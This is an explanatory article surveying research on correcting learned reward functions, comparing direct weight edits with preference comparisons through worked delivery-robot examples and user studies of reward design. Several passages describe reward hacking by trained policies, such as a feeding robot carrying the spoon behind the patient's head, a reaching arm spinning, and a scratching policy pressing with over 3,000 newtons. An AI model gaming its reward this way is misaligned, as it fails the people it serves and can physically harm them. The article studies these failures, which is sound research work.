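# Correcting a learned reward function: direct edits compared with preference comparisons

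## Two ways to correct a learned reward function

A reward function assigns a number to a state, an action, a whole course of behaviour (a trajectory) or a written response. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system to maximise the sum of these numbers, and the behaviour rule it learns is called its policy. A reward function is easy to write for a game with a score, but hard to write for most other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is not clear which one. A learned reward function avoids this difficulty because an algorithm fits it to data from people, who supply demonstrations or pick the better of two behaviours.

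A learned reward function is often wrong, and people who notice can correct it in two ways. In a direct edit, they change a number, a term or the structure of the function themselves, which requires some idea of what the numbers do. In a preference comparison, they choose the better of two behaviours, and an algorithm computes the change to the function. This requires only a judgment of behaviour, but the person cannot control which numbers change.

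### Weights, features and comparisons

The simplest reward functions are linear. A linear reward measures several features of the behaviour, such as time taken, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results:

$$r(\xi) = w_1\phi_1(\xi) + w_2\phi_2(\xi) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(\xi)$$

Here $\xi$ is the trajectory, $\phi_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ in it, and the weight $w_i$ is how much one unit of that feature adds to or subtracts from the reward.

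Suppose a delivery robot's learned reward gives +1 for each minute saved and −2 for each spill, but its owner would score a spill at −5. On route A the robot saves 4 minutes and spills once; on route B it does neither. The learned reward is 4 − 2 = 2 for A and 0 for B, so the robot takes A. By the owner's values, A is worth 4 − 5 = −1, so the robot should have taken B. The learned reward is a proxy reward, which is the function that the system actually optimises and which may differ from what people want.

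For language models, the learned reward function is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. None of its parameters is labeled "length" or "politeness", so anyone who wants to edit it directly must first find the feature in the network.

Most methods that learn from comparisons rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one option a logistic function of the difference in reward:

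$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

When two options have equal rewards, the predicted probability of choosing either is one half. The robot's learned reward puts A ahead by 2, so it predicts that people will choose A with probability 0.88. To fit the reward, an algorithm looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

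Christiano and colleagues ran the fitting in a loop. The policy acts, and the system shows a person pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour. The algorithm then refits the reward to all the answers so far, and the policy trains on the refitted reward. Contractors who had read a sentence or two about each task typically took three to five seconds to answer, and the experiments used between half an hour and five hours of human time. The fitting procedure assumes a 10 per cent chance that any given answer is random, because people make mistakes at some constant rate however obvious the choice.

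### How the fit goes wrong

A learned reward function can agree with nearly all of the preference comparisons and still produce policies that often fail. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch. Each task had a predefined true reward, which a program used to label 52,326 pairs of trajectories without human input. The fitted rewards picked the better of two unseen trajectories 93 to 98 per cent of the time, but policies trained on them succeeded in only 10 per cent of reaching attempts, 60 per cent of feedings and 1 per cent of scratchings. Policies trained on the true reward succeeded in 83, 99 and 97 per cent, respectively.

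The failures have different causes and call for different repairs. In the feeding data, most trajectories brought the spoon up from in front of the face, so the signed difference between spoon and mouth predicted the labels about as well as the plain distance did. The reward model learned the signed difference, and the robot learned to carry the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head, where that difference is lower still. In the reaching task, the learned reward rose slightly with joint speed, which is not part of the true reward, and the arm folded up and spun. When Tien and colleagues removed the food from the reward model's input, feeding success fell from 97 per cent to 4 per cent. Scratching failed because a proper scratch depends on contact, movement and force all at once, and the reward model did not capture this combination even with more data or a bigger network. Adding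 an input that recorded whether a scratch had happened helped a great deal.

This behaviour is reward hacking, because it scores highly on the proxy reward but fails at what people want. The experiments are a somewhat harsher test than a person making a correction would face, because all the comparisons were collected beforehand. A person who has watched the arm spin can say that spinning is worse than reaching. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons while the policy trained kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

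### Kinds of correction

These failures suggest what a person might want to change. For the delivery robot the possibilities are:

- the sign of a weight, if the learned reward somehow pays for spills;
- the size of a weight, such as −5 for a spill in place of −2;
- the deletion of a feature that should not count, say the number of left turns;
- the addition of a feature that the reward lacks, such as whether the parcel reached the right door;
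- the value of particular situations, for instance −20 for a spill in a hospital corridor and −5 for one anywhere else.

A direct edit that adds, removes or redefines a feature is a structural edit. (Work on removing a reward model's bias towards long answers belongs with the deletions, although there an algorithm usually does the cutting.)

A linear reward works less well when a preference depends on the situation. The robot's reward subtracts the same amount for every spill, so the hospital rule needs either its own feature or a table with an entry for each situation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give an example from language, where no single weight on conciseness suits both a summary and a piece of creative writing. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, go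 further and argue that some preferences, such as a wish for fair outcomes among several people, may not fit any single additive reward.

### The robot's reward, corrected both ways

Suppose the owner compares routes A and B and chooses B. If she makes no mistakes, her choice shows only that a spill is worse for her than 4 extra minutes, so a penalty of 5 or 500 would fit. If she then accepts one spill to save 6 minutes, the penalty must be between 4 and 6. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) sets out the general linear case, in which each answer confines the weights to one side of a plane through the space of possible weights. According to *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), randomly sampled constraints of this kind shrink the set of remaining reward functions exponentially.

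That speed depends on correct answers. If the owner hurries and wrongly picks A in the first comparison, a method that discards every value contradicting an answer will discard the true one, and no later answer can restore it. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) reports that such methods are highly vulnerable to false answers unless they are designed to tolerate some.

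Bradley–Terry fitting adjusts the weights without discarding anything outright, but it may not adjust them the way the owner expects. In a gradient step, each weight moves in proportion to how much the two routes differ in its feature. A and B differ by 4 minutes and one spill, so the weight on minutes moves four times as far as the weight on spills. If time were measured in hours, the split would be quite different. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 takes the weights from +1 and −2 to about +0.65 and −2.09. The robot will now spill only to save more than 3.2 minutes, up from 2. Most of this improvement comes from the lower weight on minutes.

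Now suppose that the reward also correctly subtracted 0.5 for each percentage point of battery used. The two routes use the same amount of battery, so comparing them does not change that weight. But a percentage point of battery used to count as much as half a minute and now counts as much as 0.77 minutes, although the owner never expressed a view about batteries. Comparisons that set battery use against time would correct this, and an algorithm that refits to all earlier answers may already have some.

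With a direct edit, the owner changes only the spill weight, but it is hard for her to know what number to choose. Doubling the penalty to −4 moves it in the right direction but leaves it too small, even though the change feels like a firm correction. Routes A and B now tie at 0, and the robot still spills to save 4.5 minutes. That trade gains half a point under the robot's reward function and loses half a point under hers.

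Behaviour also doesn't change in proportion to the penalty. If the town has spill-prone short cuts that save 3, 4.5 and 7 minutes, the robot takes all three at a penalty of 2, two at 4, and one at both 5 and 6.9. Hayes and colleagues make the same point about a power system, where doubling the reward for output need not double the output. They say engineers usually set the weights, train, watch the result and set the weights again, and they call this process semi-blind.

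### What comparisons cannot settle

Even an owner who never errs cannot teach everything by comparison, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same choices.

The simplest case is a constant shift. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding 10 to every route's reward leaves the probability of choosing A at 0.88. For language models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that one can add any amount that depends only on the prompt. This does no harm when a policy chooses among responses to the same prompt, but it means that the raw score of a single response doesn't measure its quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to. Raw scores can also mislead anyone who reads a learned reward before editing it, because people may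 quite like a state with a reward of −3.

Adding a constant to the reward becomes harmful when trajectories can differ in length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a grid world in which the agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the formula still predicts the same choices between clips of equal length, but the agent now receives +1 per step and maximizes its total reward by never reaching the goal.

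Comparisons reveal the size of a weight only if people sometimes make mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that error-free choices reveal only the order of the options, while choices with Bradley–Terry noise also reveal magnitude, because the error rate depends on how far apart the options are. An owner whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula would pick A over B 27 per cent of the time, and the 6-minute route over the slow one 73 per cent of the time. Those two percentages determine both weights, +1 and −5, exactly. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data. Researchers also dispute what people's choices reflect, and *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that choice frequencies alone cannot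 separate reward from attention and default habits.

Other kinds of question can remove some of this ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that estimate both an average and a spread for each response. Pairwise comparisons don't determine the shift or scale of these estimates. Judging each response on its own, once against a lower standard and once against a higher one, determines both.

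Ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the answers leads to the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues find that most sources of data are good enough for computing the best policy in the environment where people gave the data. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a safe action yields 0 and a gamble yields either −10 or a prize, with equal probability. Comparisons would rank the three outcomes the same way whether the prize is 9 or 11, but the gamble is worth taking only if it is 11.

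Features that always occur together cause a more practical problem, because a learner can't tell which one matters. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) recounts the example of the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always on the right and agents can learn to run right instead of fetching it. Preference comparisons have the same problem. If spills and cobbled squares always appear on the same routes, then rewards of −5 for spills alone, −5 for cobbles alone, or −2.5 for each all predict the same choices.

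Even a partial correlation between two qualities in the training data is enough to harm a learned reward function. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar defined a true reward with a weight of ¼ on truthfulness and ¾ on following instructions, used it to label pairs of responses, and varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data. On new pairs from the same mix, accuracy fell only from 69.3 per cent at zero correlation to 67.6 per cent at a correlation of 0.9. On pairs where the correlation was reversed, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent, where chance is 50. The correlation in the full dataset they drew on was 0.63, so the concern is realistic.

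A direct edit can resolve such a case in one step if the person can see both features and knows which one matters. A comparison can also resolve it, but only if someone constructs a pair that separates the two features by including a cobbled route without a spill.

### Four tests of a correction

A correction can pass one test and fail another, so it matters which test a study applied.

Where experimenters know the true reward, they can measure how well the corrected one matches it. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses several measures, including the probability that the learner assigns to the true reward and the dot product of learned and true weights. A bad reward can still score well on measures of direction. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of weights point the same way, the robot's original reward scores 0.965 against the owner's and the half-corrected one scores 0.999,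 yet both lead to spills that she would refuse. The result also depends on the situations used for the comparison. Tien and colleagues found that rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the truth than rewards learned from clean ones on the training situations, but further from it on the situations that arose once a policy trained. For the true reward to be known, either a program must generate the answers or experimenters must teach people the values beforehand, as Knox and colleagues did by explaining a delivery game to their subjects in dollars.

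Experimenters measure the resulting behaviour separately. They train or plan a policy on the corrected reward and score what it does, using the true reward if there is one and human judgment if not. Knox and colleagues score a random policy as 0 and the best possible policy as 1, and count anything above 0.9 as near optimal. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) points out that different weights need not lead to different paths. In the town with three short cuts, penalties of 4.6 and 6.9 produce identical deliveries, so both would pass a test in that town alone. The deliveries would differ if the town gained a short cut that saved 6 minutes.

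Consistency on repetition means that the same person makes the same correction when shown the same reward function or pair again. This test is easy to run because it needs no known truth, but it proves little by itself. An owner who writes −4 every time is consistent whether or not that value is right. Inconsistency is not always a fault, because people can answer differently when two options are close. An owner who follows the Bradley–Terry formula gives the same answer to the A-or-B question both times only 61 per cent of the time, because the routes are close by her values. For a pair 5 points apart, she gives the same answer 99 per cent of the time. Repeat agreement therefore means little without some measure of how hard the pairs were.

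The last requirement is that the correction has no off-target effects, meaning changes in behaviour that the person did not intend. The battery weight above was one example. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) report another in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They subtracted a penalty for length from a reward model's score and trained a small language model on the result. The responses got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Neither happened in training without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can distinguish this outcome from a correction without off-target effects. Detecting it requires examining the trained policy and features that nobody meant to change.

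## Experts who retune reward functions by hand

Reinforcement learning specialists routinely edit reward functions directly, often in the semi-blind cycle of training, watching and reweighting that Hayes and colleagues describe. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92 per cent said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. For *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) asked researchers who train self-driving cars a similar question. All eight author groups that described their process had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or features until the policy satisfied them.

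People wrote the reward functions in these studies by hand, so the studies are evidence about how well experts adjust weights and terms, but they don't directly test edits to learned reward functions. Editing a learned reward is probably harder, since the editor did not choose its features or scale.

### What the tuned weights add up to

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on driving and examined ten in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to calculate the total reward for a car that stays parked and for a car that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher total.

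The other two failed a test of risk. If a car succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway, there is some $p$ at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

Suppose a self-driving car earns 100 points for completing a 10-kilometre trip and 50 for completing half of it, and loses 100 for a collision. A crash halfway then totals −50 points, and staying parked totals 0, so the car maximizes its expected reward by setting off whenever its chance of completing the trip is above one third. Although one collision cancels the reward for a whole trip, the car should still set off if it will crash on almost two trips out of three, which is about one collision every 10 kilometres. To demand a million kilometres per collision, the penalty would have to be about 10 million points. An expert who starts at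 100 and raises the penalty in small steps, watching the result, is unlikely to reach that number.

Knox and colleagues converted each break-even point into kilometres per collision and compared it with rough estimates for American drivers. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old's. The strictest would approve of a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver. (One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world safety is the wrong standard.)

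Knox and colleagues consider the objection that, with a huge collision penalty, an algorithm that still drives badly may learn never to move. They reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. The reward values that help an algorithm learn can differ from those that express what people want, and trial and error tends to produce a mixture of the two.

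The same mixture appears in reward shaping, where designers add rewards for behaviour they expect to lead to success. At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, for example by rewarding a car for staying near the centre of its lane. None of the eight that Knox and colleagues studied in detail explicitly separated the shaping terms from the true reward. In the racing game, the cars missed the best line through the track partly because their reward favoured staying in the middle.

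### The Hungry-Thirsty task

Nobody knows the true reward for real driving, so it is hard to tell how wrong an expert's weights are. Booth and colleagues used a much smaller problem with an exactly defined goal. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner, water in another, and some walls in its way. It has 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. On each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

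A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. The task's own score is a good choice. The table shows it beside the rewards of two participants, whom Booth and colleagues call P23 and P25.

| State of the agent | Task score | P23 | P25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fed, thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
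| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 30 participants came from four American research universities. Seventeen were PhD students, seven advanced undergraduates, five master's students and one a postdoctoral researcher. A thorough course in reinforcement learning was enough to qualify, so calling them experts slightly overstates their experience. Each had an hour to choose the four numbers, a learning algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents while thinking aloud. Each received $40, plus $10 if their agent finished in the top ten. The first 12 participants struggled on a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four grid.

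Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by computing the best policy for it and comparing that policy's task score with the highest possible task score. This kept chance variation in training from affecting the result. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 did when the two were in opposite corners. So 53 per cent of participants submitted a reward that failed to express the task in at least some layouts, even though they had only four numbers to choose.

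P23's reward works when the food is close to the water but fails when it is far away. An agent that stands at the water and drinks earns about 0.5 a step. If the food is three steps away, a round trip earns 0.5 on each step out, 1 on each of roughly ten steps of eating before thirst returns, and −0.05 on each step back. That comes to about 11 points in 16 steps, or 0.7 a step, so the agent goes to eat. If the food is nine steps away, a round trip earns 14 points in 28 steps, or only 0.5 a step. That assumes the agent reaches the food before it gets thirsty, but on about 61 per cent of outward journeys it would get thirsty first. The agent therefore does better to stay at the water, hungry, for the whole episode.

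### Ranking states instead of adding up rewards

The most common mistake was to rank the four states by how good each one was and assign numbers in that order, as 83 per cent of participants did in the recordings. P25 reasoned that the best state was to be neither hungry nor thirsty, the worst was to be both, and being free of thirst was better than being free of hunger. The resulting function rewards the agent for being hungry beside the water and penalises it for being fed but thirsty, which the task counts as success, so the best policy is to drink forever.

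A learning algorithm maximises total reward over time, so a small reward that the agent can collect on every step can outweigh a large one that takes effort to reach. Only 30 per cent of participants mentioned anything like this. One of them, P23, said during the session that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would sit at the water and collect it. P23's reward function still gives 0.5 for exactly that state, so in this case knowing the principle wasn't enough to get the number right. Booth and colleagues note that earlier work found the same short-sightedness in non-experts giving feedback to a learning agent.

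All the available algorithms could learn from the plain task score, but 97 per cent of participants added shaping rewards anyway. In a later comparison of 107 rewards that participants had tried, the plain score was the best for two of the four algorithms.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues also asked whether experts fitted their rewards too closely to the algorithm they were using. They took the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easy layouts. They retrained agents on every reward those participants had tried, using three standard algorithms (A2C, DDQN and PPO) with fixed settings. They counted a submitted reward as overfitted if one the participant had abandoned clearly beat it on at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of the 22 participants (68 per cent) had overfitted.

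For the 68 per cent figure, "clearly" better meant 20,000 more fed steps over 5,000 training episodes, an average of four more per 200-step episode, with at least one of three algorithms. The test ignored the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen. I'd therefore read the figure as the share of people who tried a better reward (for some standard algorithm) and gave it up, not as the share whose reward worked with only one algorithm.

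Some participants clearly submitted a worse reward function than one they had already tried. One tried a reward function that gave 138,092 fed steps with DDQN, about 28 per episode, and then submitted one that gave 1,031, or about one every five episodes.

Booth and colleagues found similar evidence in experiments without participants. They trained agents on 5,196 different rewards and ranked the rewards by the resulting task scores. They then changed either the learning rate or the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to immediate ones, and ranked the rewards again. The rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was only 0.04 to 0.12. Each score averaged ten training runs, and noise in those averages would lower the correlation somewhat. But the extreme cases held up over 1,000 further runs, including one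 reward that did far better with a discount factor of 0.8 than with 0.99.

Watching a policy is a poor guide to whether a reward edit was right, because if the behaviour improves, the new reward may be closer to what the designer wants or may just suit the current training settings. Booth and colleagues recommend writing the reward twice, once to define the task and once to help the algorithm learn. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for the second purpose. They also accept it when watching a policy changes the designer's mind about what the task is, provided the edit reflects only that change of mind.

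### Treating a written reward as evidence

Another response is to expect the written numbers to be wrong and have the robot work out what the designer probably meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, assume that designers write rewards that produce good behaviour in the situations they had in mind, and that the numbers mean little beyond those situations. The robot then infers a probability for each possible true reward:

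$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the weights the designer wrote, $\tilde M$ is the environment she wrote them for, and $w$ is a candidate for the true weights. The robot works out how it would behave in $\tilde M$ under the written weights, with $\tilde\phi$ as the feature totals of that behaviour, and then scores the behaviour by the candidate weights. The divisor $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate gains probability only if the written reward did well compared with the alternatives. $P(w)$ is the candidate's prior probability, and $\beta$ is how good a designer the robot assumes she is.

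Suppose the delivery robot's owner values a spill at −5 but writes −4 after testing the robot in a town with two spill-prone short cuts, which save 3 and 7 minutes. With −4, the robot takes only the short cut that saves 7 minutes. If the true value of a spill is −5, this behaviour is worth 7 − 5 = 2 to her, while taking both short cuts or neither would be worth 0. With $\beta = 1$ and one possible written reward for each of these three behaviours, the probability that she would write −4 is $e^2/(e^2 + 1 + 1)$, or 0.79. The same calculation gives 0.71 if the true value is −4, and 0.27 if it is −2 or −8. Her written −4 is therefore slightly better evidence for a true value of −5 than for −4.

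The method matters most for things the designer never thought about. In the main example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. The training map had no lava, so the lava total in $\tilde\phi$ is 0 whatever reward she wrote. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the numerator or the denominator of the fraction, and the probabilities of its possible values don't change. The robot treats a written weight of 0 for lava as uninformative. It samples several plausible rewards, plans for the worst of them, and goes around the lava.

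This worked in simulation, even when the robot had no lava feature and saw only 50 raw measurements per square. It worked less well when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted squares into known terrain types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a robot that plans for the worst would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. Similarly, if a spill cost of 8 were among its samples, the delivery robot would refuse the 7-minute short cut that its owner wants it to take.

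Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on rewards written by a program, not by human designers. The study by Booth and colleagues partly supports the method. Eleven of its 30 participants wrote rewards that worked in the easy layouts and failed in harder ones, as the method assumes. But another five wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, so a robot using the method would be learning from bad behaviour. The method also treats designers' errors as random, but most participants made the systematic error of using rewards to rank states. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work.

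### One environment at a time

A designer choosing one set of weights for many environments has to consider all the environments at once, and a change that fixes the robot's behavior in one may break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The robot treats each reward as evidence about one underlying goal and combines them. If the delivery robot's owner writes −4 for the town above and −6 for a town whose only shortcut saves 4.5 minutes, the two numbers don't conflict, because the first suggests a spill penalty between 3 and 7 and the second suggests one above 4.5.

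A user study asked people to design rewards for navigation on a grid, either for one environment at a time or for all of them together, and measured how long they took, how good the result was and how easy they found the process. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) summarises the finding as less burden on the designer when each environment is handled separately. Participants wrote these rewards by hand, and the advantage depends partly on the algorithm that combines the separate rewards.

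He and Dragan use the same kind of inference to choose which environment the designer should see next. They pick the one where a new reward would narrow down the candidates most. For the delivery robot, after the owner has written −4, a town with a 4.5-minute short cut is a good choice, because spill penalties of 4 and 5 lead to different routes there. A town where every plausible penalty leads to the same route would not help narrow down the candidates.

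Researchers tested a new method for choosing which traffic scene a reward designer sees next. They recruited 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who had ten minutes to learn six features of a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane, such as its speed and its distance from other vehicles. The experts then designed rewards over four rounds. The next scene was chosen by the new method, at random, or by ranking scenes by how close the obstacles and other cars were. On unseen scenes, rewards designed with the new method caused the fewest violations on average, such as collisions, stops or leaving the track.

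The experts revised their rewards under all three conditions, so this result shows the value of well-chosen scenes rather than of revision itself. He and Dragan had no true reward to compare with, and their list of seven violations left out some bad driving, such as tailgating. Still, some of the most useful scenes looked easy. In simulation, the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, a failure that an expert who tested only the busiest traffic could easily have missed.

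### Automated retuning

Language models now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods. In its experiments, the language model Claude Opus 5 writes rewards as short programs, an algorithm trains a policy on each, and the model revises the most promising reward based on the results. Most of the programs are weighted sums, and after the first round the model mainly retunes coefficients and makes few large structural edits. The researchers attribute the diminishing returns from further rounds to this pattern.

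Retuning can improve a policy without bringing the reward any closer to the one the benchmark's designers wrote. The researchers ran four methods on ten Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm does things such as press a button or open a drawer, and measured the distance between the retuned reward and the designers' reward over five rounds. The distance fell significantly in only 1 of the 40 combinations of task and method, and rose in 10. The researchers also limited one method to 16 candidate rewards. On seven of the ten tasks, it did about equally well whether it used them all in one round or spread them over several rounds of revision. Revision helped on the other three, which were harder to solve.

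People in this study judged the results but did not edit the reward functions. Two of the authors watched 257 clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced each one, and rated how fully the robot had completed its task. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark score on Meta-World. The correlation was only 0.36 on Assistax, where a robot cares for a person by feeding them or scratching an itch, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid robot walks or crawls. These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both authors, and few tasks. The 95 per cent interval for Assistax runs from 0 to 0.76.

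The two weak correlations have different explanations. The one on HumanoidBench is at least partly due to the benchmark's own reward, which depends mostly on upright posture and forward speed. A scripted robot that hopped along facing backwards scored about as high as the best trained policies. The raters understandably gave low marks to nearly everything.

On Assistax the raters were too generous, giving an average rating of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average benchmark score was 0.24. The arm reached the person and held a plausible pose, but the video often didn't show whether the tool was touching the right place or how hard it was pressing. One policy for scratching an itch scored well on the benchmark's reward even though it once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. An expert who tuned the reward weights by watching video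 could have left the force penalty far too low without noticing.

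## People without AI training who read and write reward tables

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) found that people without AI training did surprisingly well at writing and reading rewards, though on easier tasks than specialists had faced in the Hungry-Thirsty study. In that study, which Booth led, reinforcement learning specialists wrote flawed rewards more than half the time, even with only four numbers to choose. The participants in *Goals vs. Rewards* worked with small rewards made by hand, and nobody corrected a learned reward function, so the results show how well untrained people write and read scores but not how well they repair them.

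### A table of scores

The study used three simulated domains. In the first, a robot carried a suitcase around a workspace. In the second, a robot stacked blocks on a table. In the third, a self-driving car picked up and dropped off a passenger and had to keep its battery charged. Six or seven true-or-false facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", described the state of each domain. Each domain had four or five actions, one of which ended the task.

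The reward table had a cell for every pairing of a fact with an action, so between 24 and 35 cells. When the robot takes an action, it collects that action's score for every fact that is true at the time:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{f \in s} R(f,a)$$

Here $s$ is the set of true facts, $a$ is the action, and $R(f,a)$ is the number in the cell. The alternative was a goal list, in which the participant ticked the facts that should be true at the end.

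Fifteen people recruited online saw a worked example of each method. They then watched a video of a robot doing a job and wrote a specification meant to produce the same behaviour. Each person did this in all three domains with both methods, which gave 45 goal lists and 45 reward tables. Five of them had taken an AI course.

Rani and colleagues checked each reward table using value iteration, an algorithm that finds the best action in each state. It repeatedly updates each state's value to the highest available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value until the values settle. The researchers counted a table as correct if the resulting behaviour matched the video.

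Suppose the robot takes three actions to reach and lift the suitcase and three more to carry it to the drop-off and put it down, then ends the task. A participant can get it to do this with one cell in the reward table that gives 50 points for ending the task while the suitcase is at the drop-off. If the participant also gives 50 points for ending the task while holding the suitcase, the robot lifts the suitcase and quits. With a discount factor of 0.9, quitting straight after the lift is worth 50 × 0.9³ = 36.5 points, while delivering first is worth 50 × 0.9⁶ = 26.6. Raising the delivery score to either 70 or 700 fixes this, so the participant needs to get the scores only roughly right.

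| Test | People | Goal lists correct | Reward tables correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing, main study | 15 | 17.78% (8 of 45) | 46.67% (21 of 45) |
| Writing, clearer videos | 5 | 73.33% (11 of 15) | 66.67% (10 of 15) |
| Writing, scores for facts only | 15 | 66.67% (10 of 15) | 66.67% (10 of 15) |
| Choosing the matching video | 15 | 93.33% (42 of 45) | 91.11% (41 of 45) |

The marking was more lenient for reward tables than for goal lists. A table counted as correct if the behaviour in the video tied with others for best, whereas a goal list counted as wrong if it left out a necessary fact. Under the paper's definition, even a table full of zeros is correct, because every behaviour then ties for best. Four of the 21 correct tables allowed such ties. Without them, the share of correct tables falls to 38 per cent, still more than twice the share for goal lists.

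### Why the goal lists failed

Participants often listed facts that were true only along the way. In the suitcase task the robot picks the case up, carries it and puts it down, and people would include the fact that the robot was holding it. No plan can satisfy such a list, because the robot can't leave the suitcase at the drop-off and still have it in hand. The participants had described the steps of the job, but a goal list describes only its end. About three quarters of the wrong lists contained facts that did not belong, and hardly any merely left something out. (The paper's own results table labels all the wrong lists as incomplete, which is presumably a slip.)

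A reward table lets people give points for intermediate steps. Someone who thinks holding the suitcase matters can give 10 points for moving while holding it, and the robot will earn them on its way to the drop-off.

In a first follow-up, Rani and colleagues changed the videos so that animations showed when a fact stopped being true. Only five people took part, but they got 73 per cent of goal lists right, so a misunderstanding that a better video could clear up had caused much of the original trouble.

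The second follow-up removed the action columns. Fifteen people, working only on the suitcase task, gave each fact a single score. Rani and colleagues suspected that the action columns had helped in the main study by letting people think through the job as a procedure. This is plausible because an action column lets a person attach points to the moment when the robot picks something up, whereas a score for a fact alone counts in every state where the fact holds.

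Without the actions, people wrote correct reward tables more often than in the main study, but goal lists improved even more, and the two tied at 67 per cent. Rani and colleagues conclude from the tie that actions had made rewards easier to write, even though reward tables improved without them. The suitcase task may also have been easier than the other two, and a table with six or seven numbers offers fewer chances for a mistake than one with 24 or more. A fair test would give people the same task with and without the action columns.

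### Extra numbers and extra effort

Most people specified more than they needed to, although Rani and colleagues had expected them to specify too little. In the main study, 16 of the 21 correct tables had more non-zero scores than the task needed, and only one had the minimum. In both follow-ups, every correct table contained extra scores.

Extra scores do no harm in the situation shown in the video, the only one in which Rani and colleagues checked the tables, but they may do harm elsewhere. For example, a robot that could walk in circles would collect the 10 points for moving with the suitcase on every move, worth 100 in total at a discount factor of 0.9. Delivering the suitcase and ending the task, counted from the same moment, would be worth only about 55, so the robot would never put it down. Rani and colleagues used domains in which agents cannot get stuck in loops, which protected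 their participants from the error that most of the experts made in the Hungry-Thirsty task.

For the same reason, the two groups' success rates aren't comparable, although the experts' rate in their hardest layout was 46.67 per cent too. The experts also faced chance events and more than one layout.

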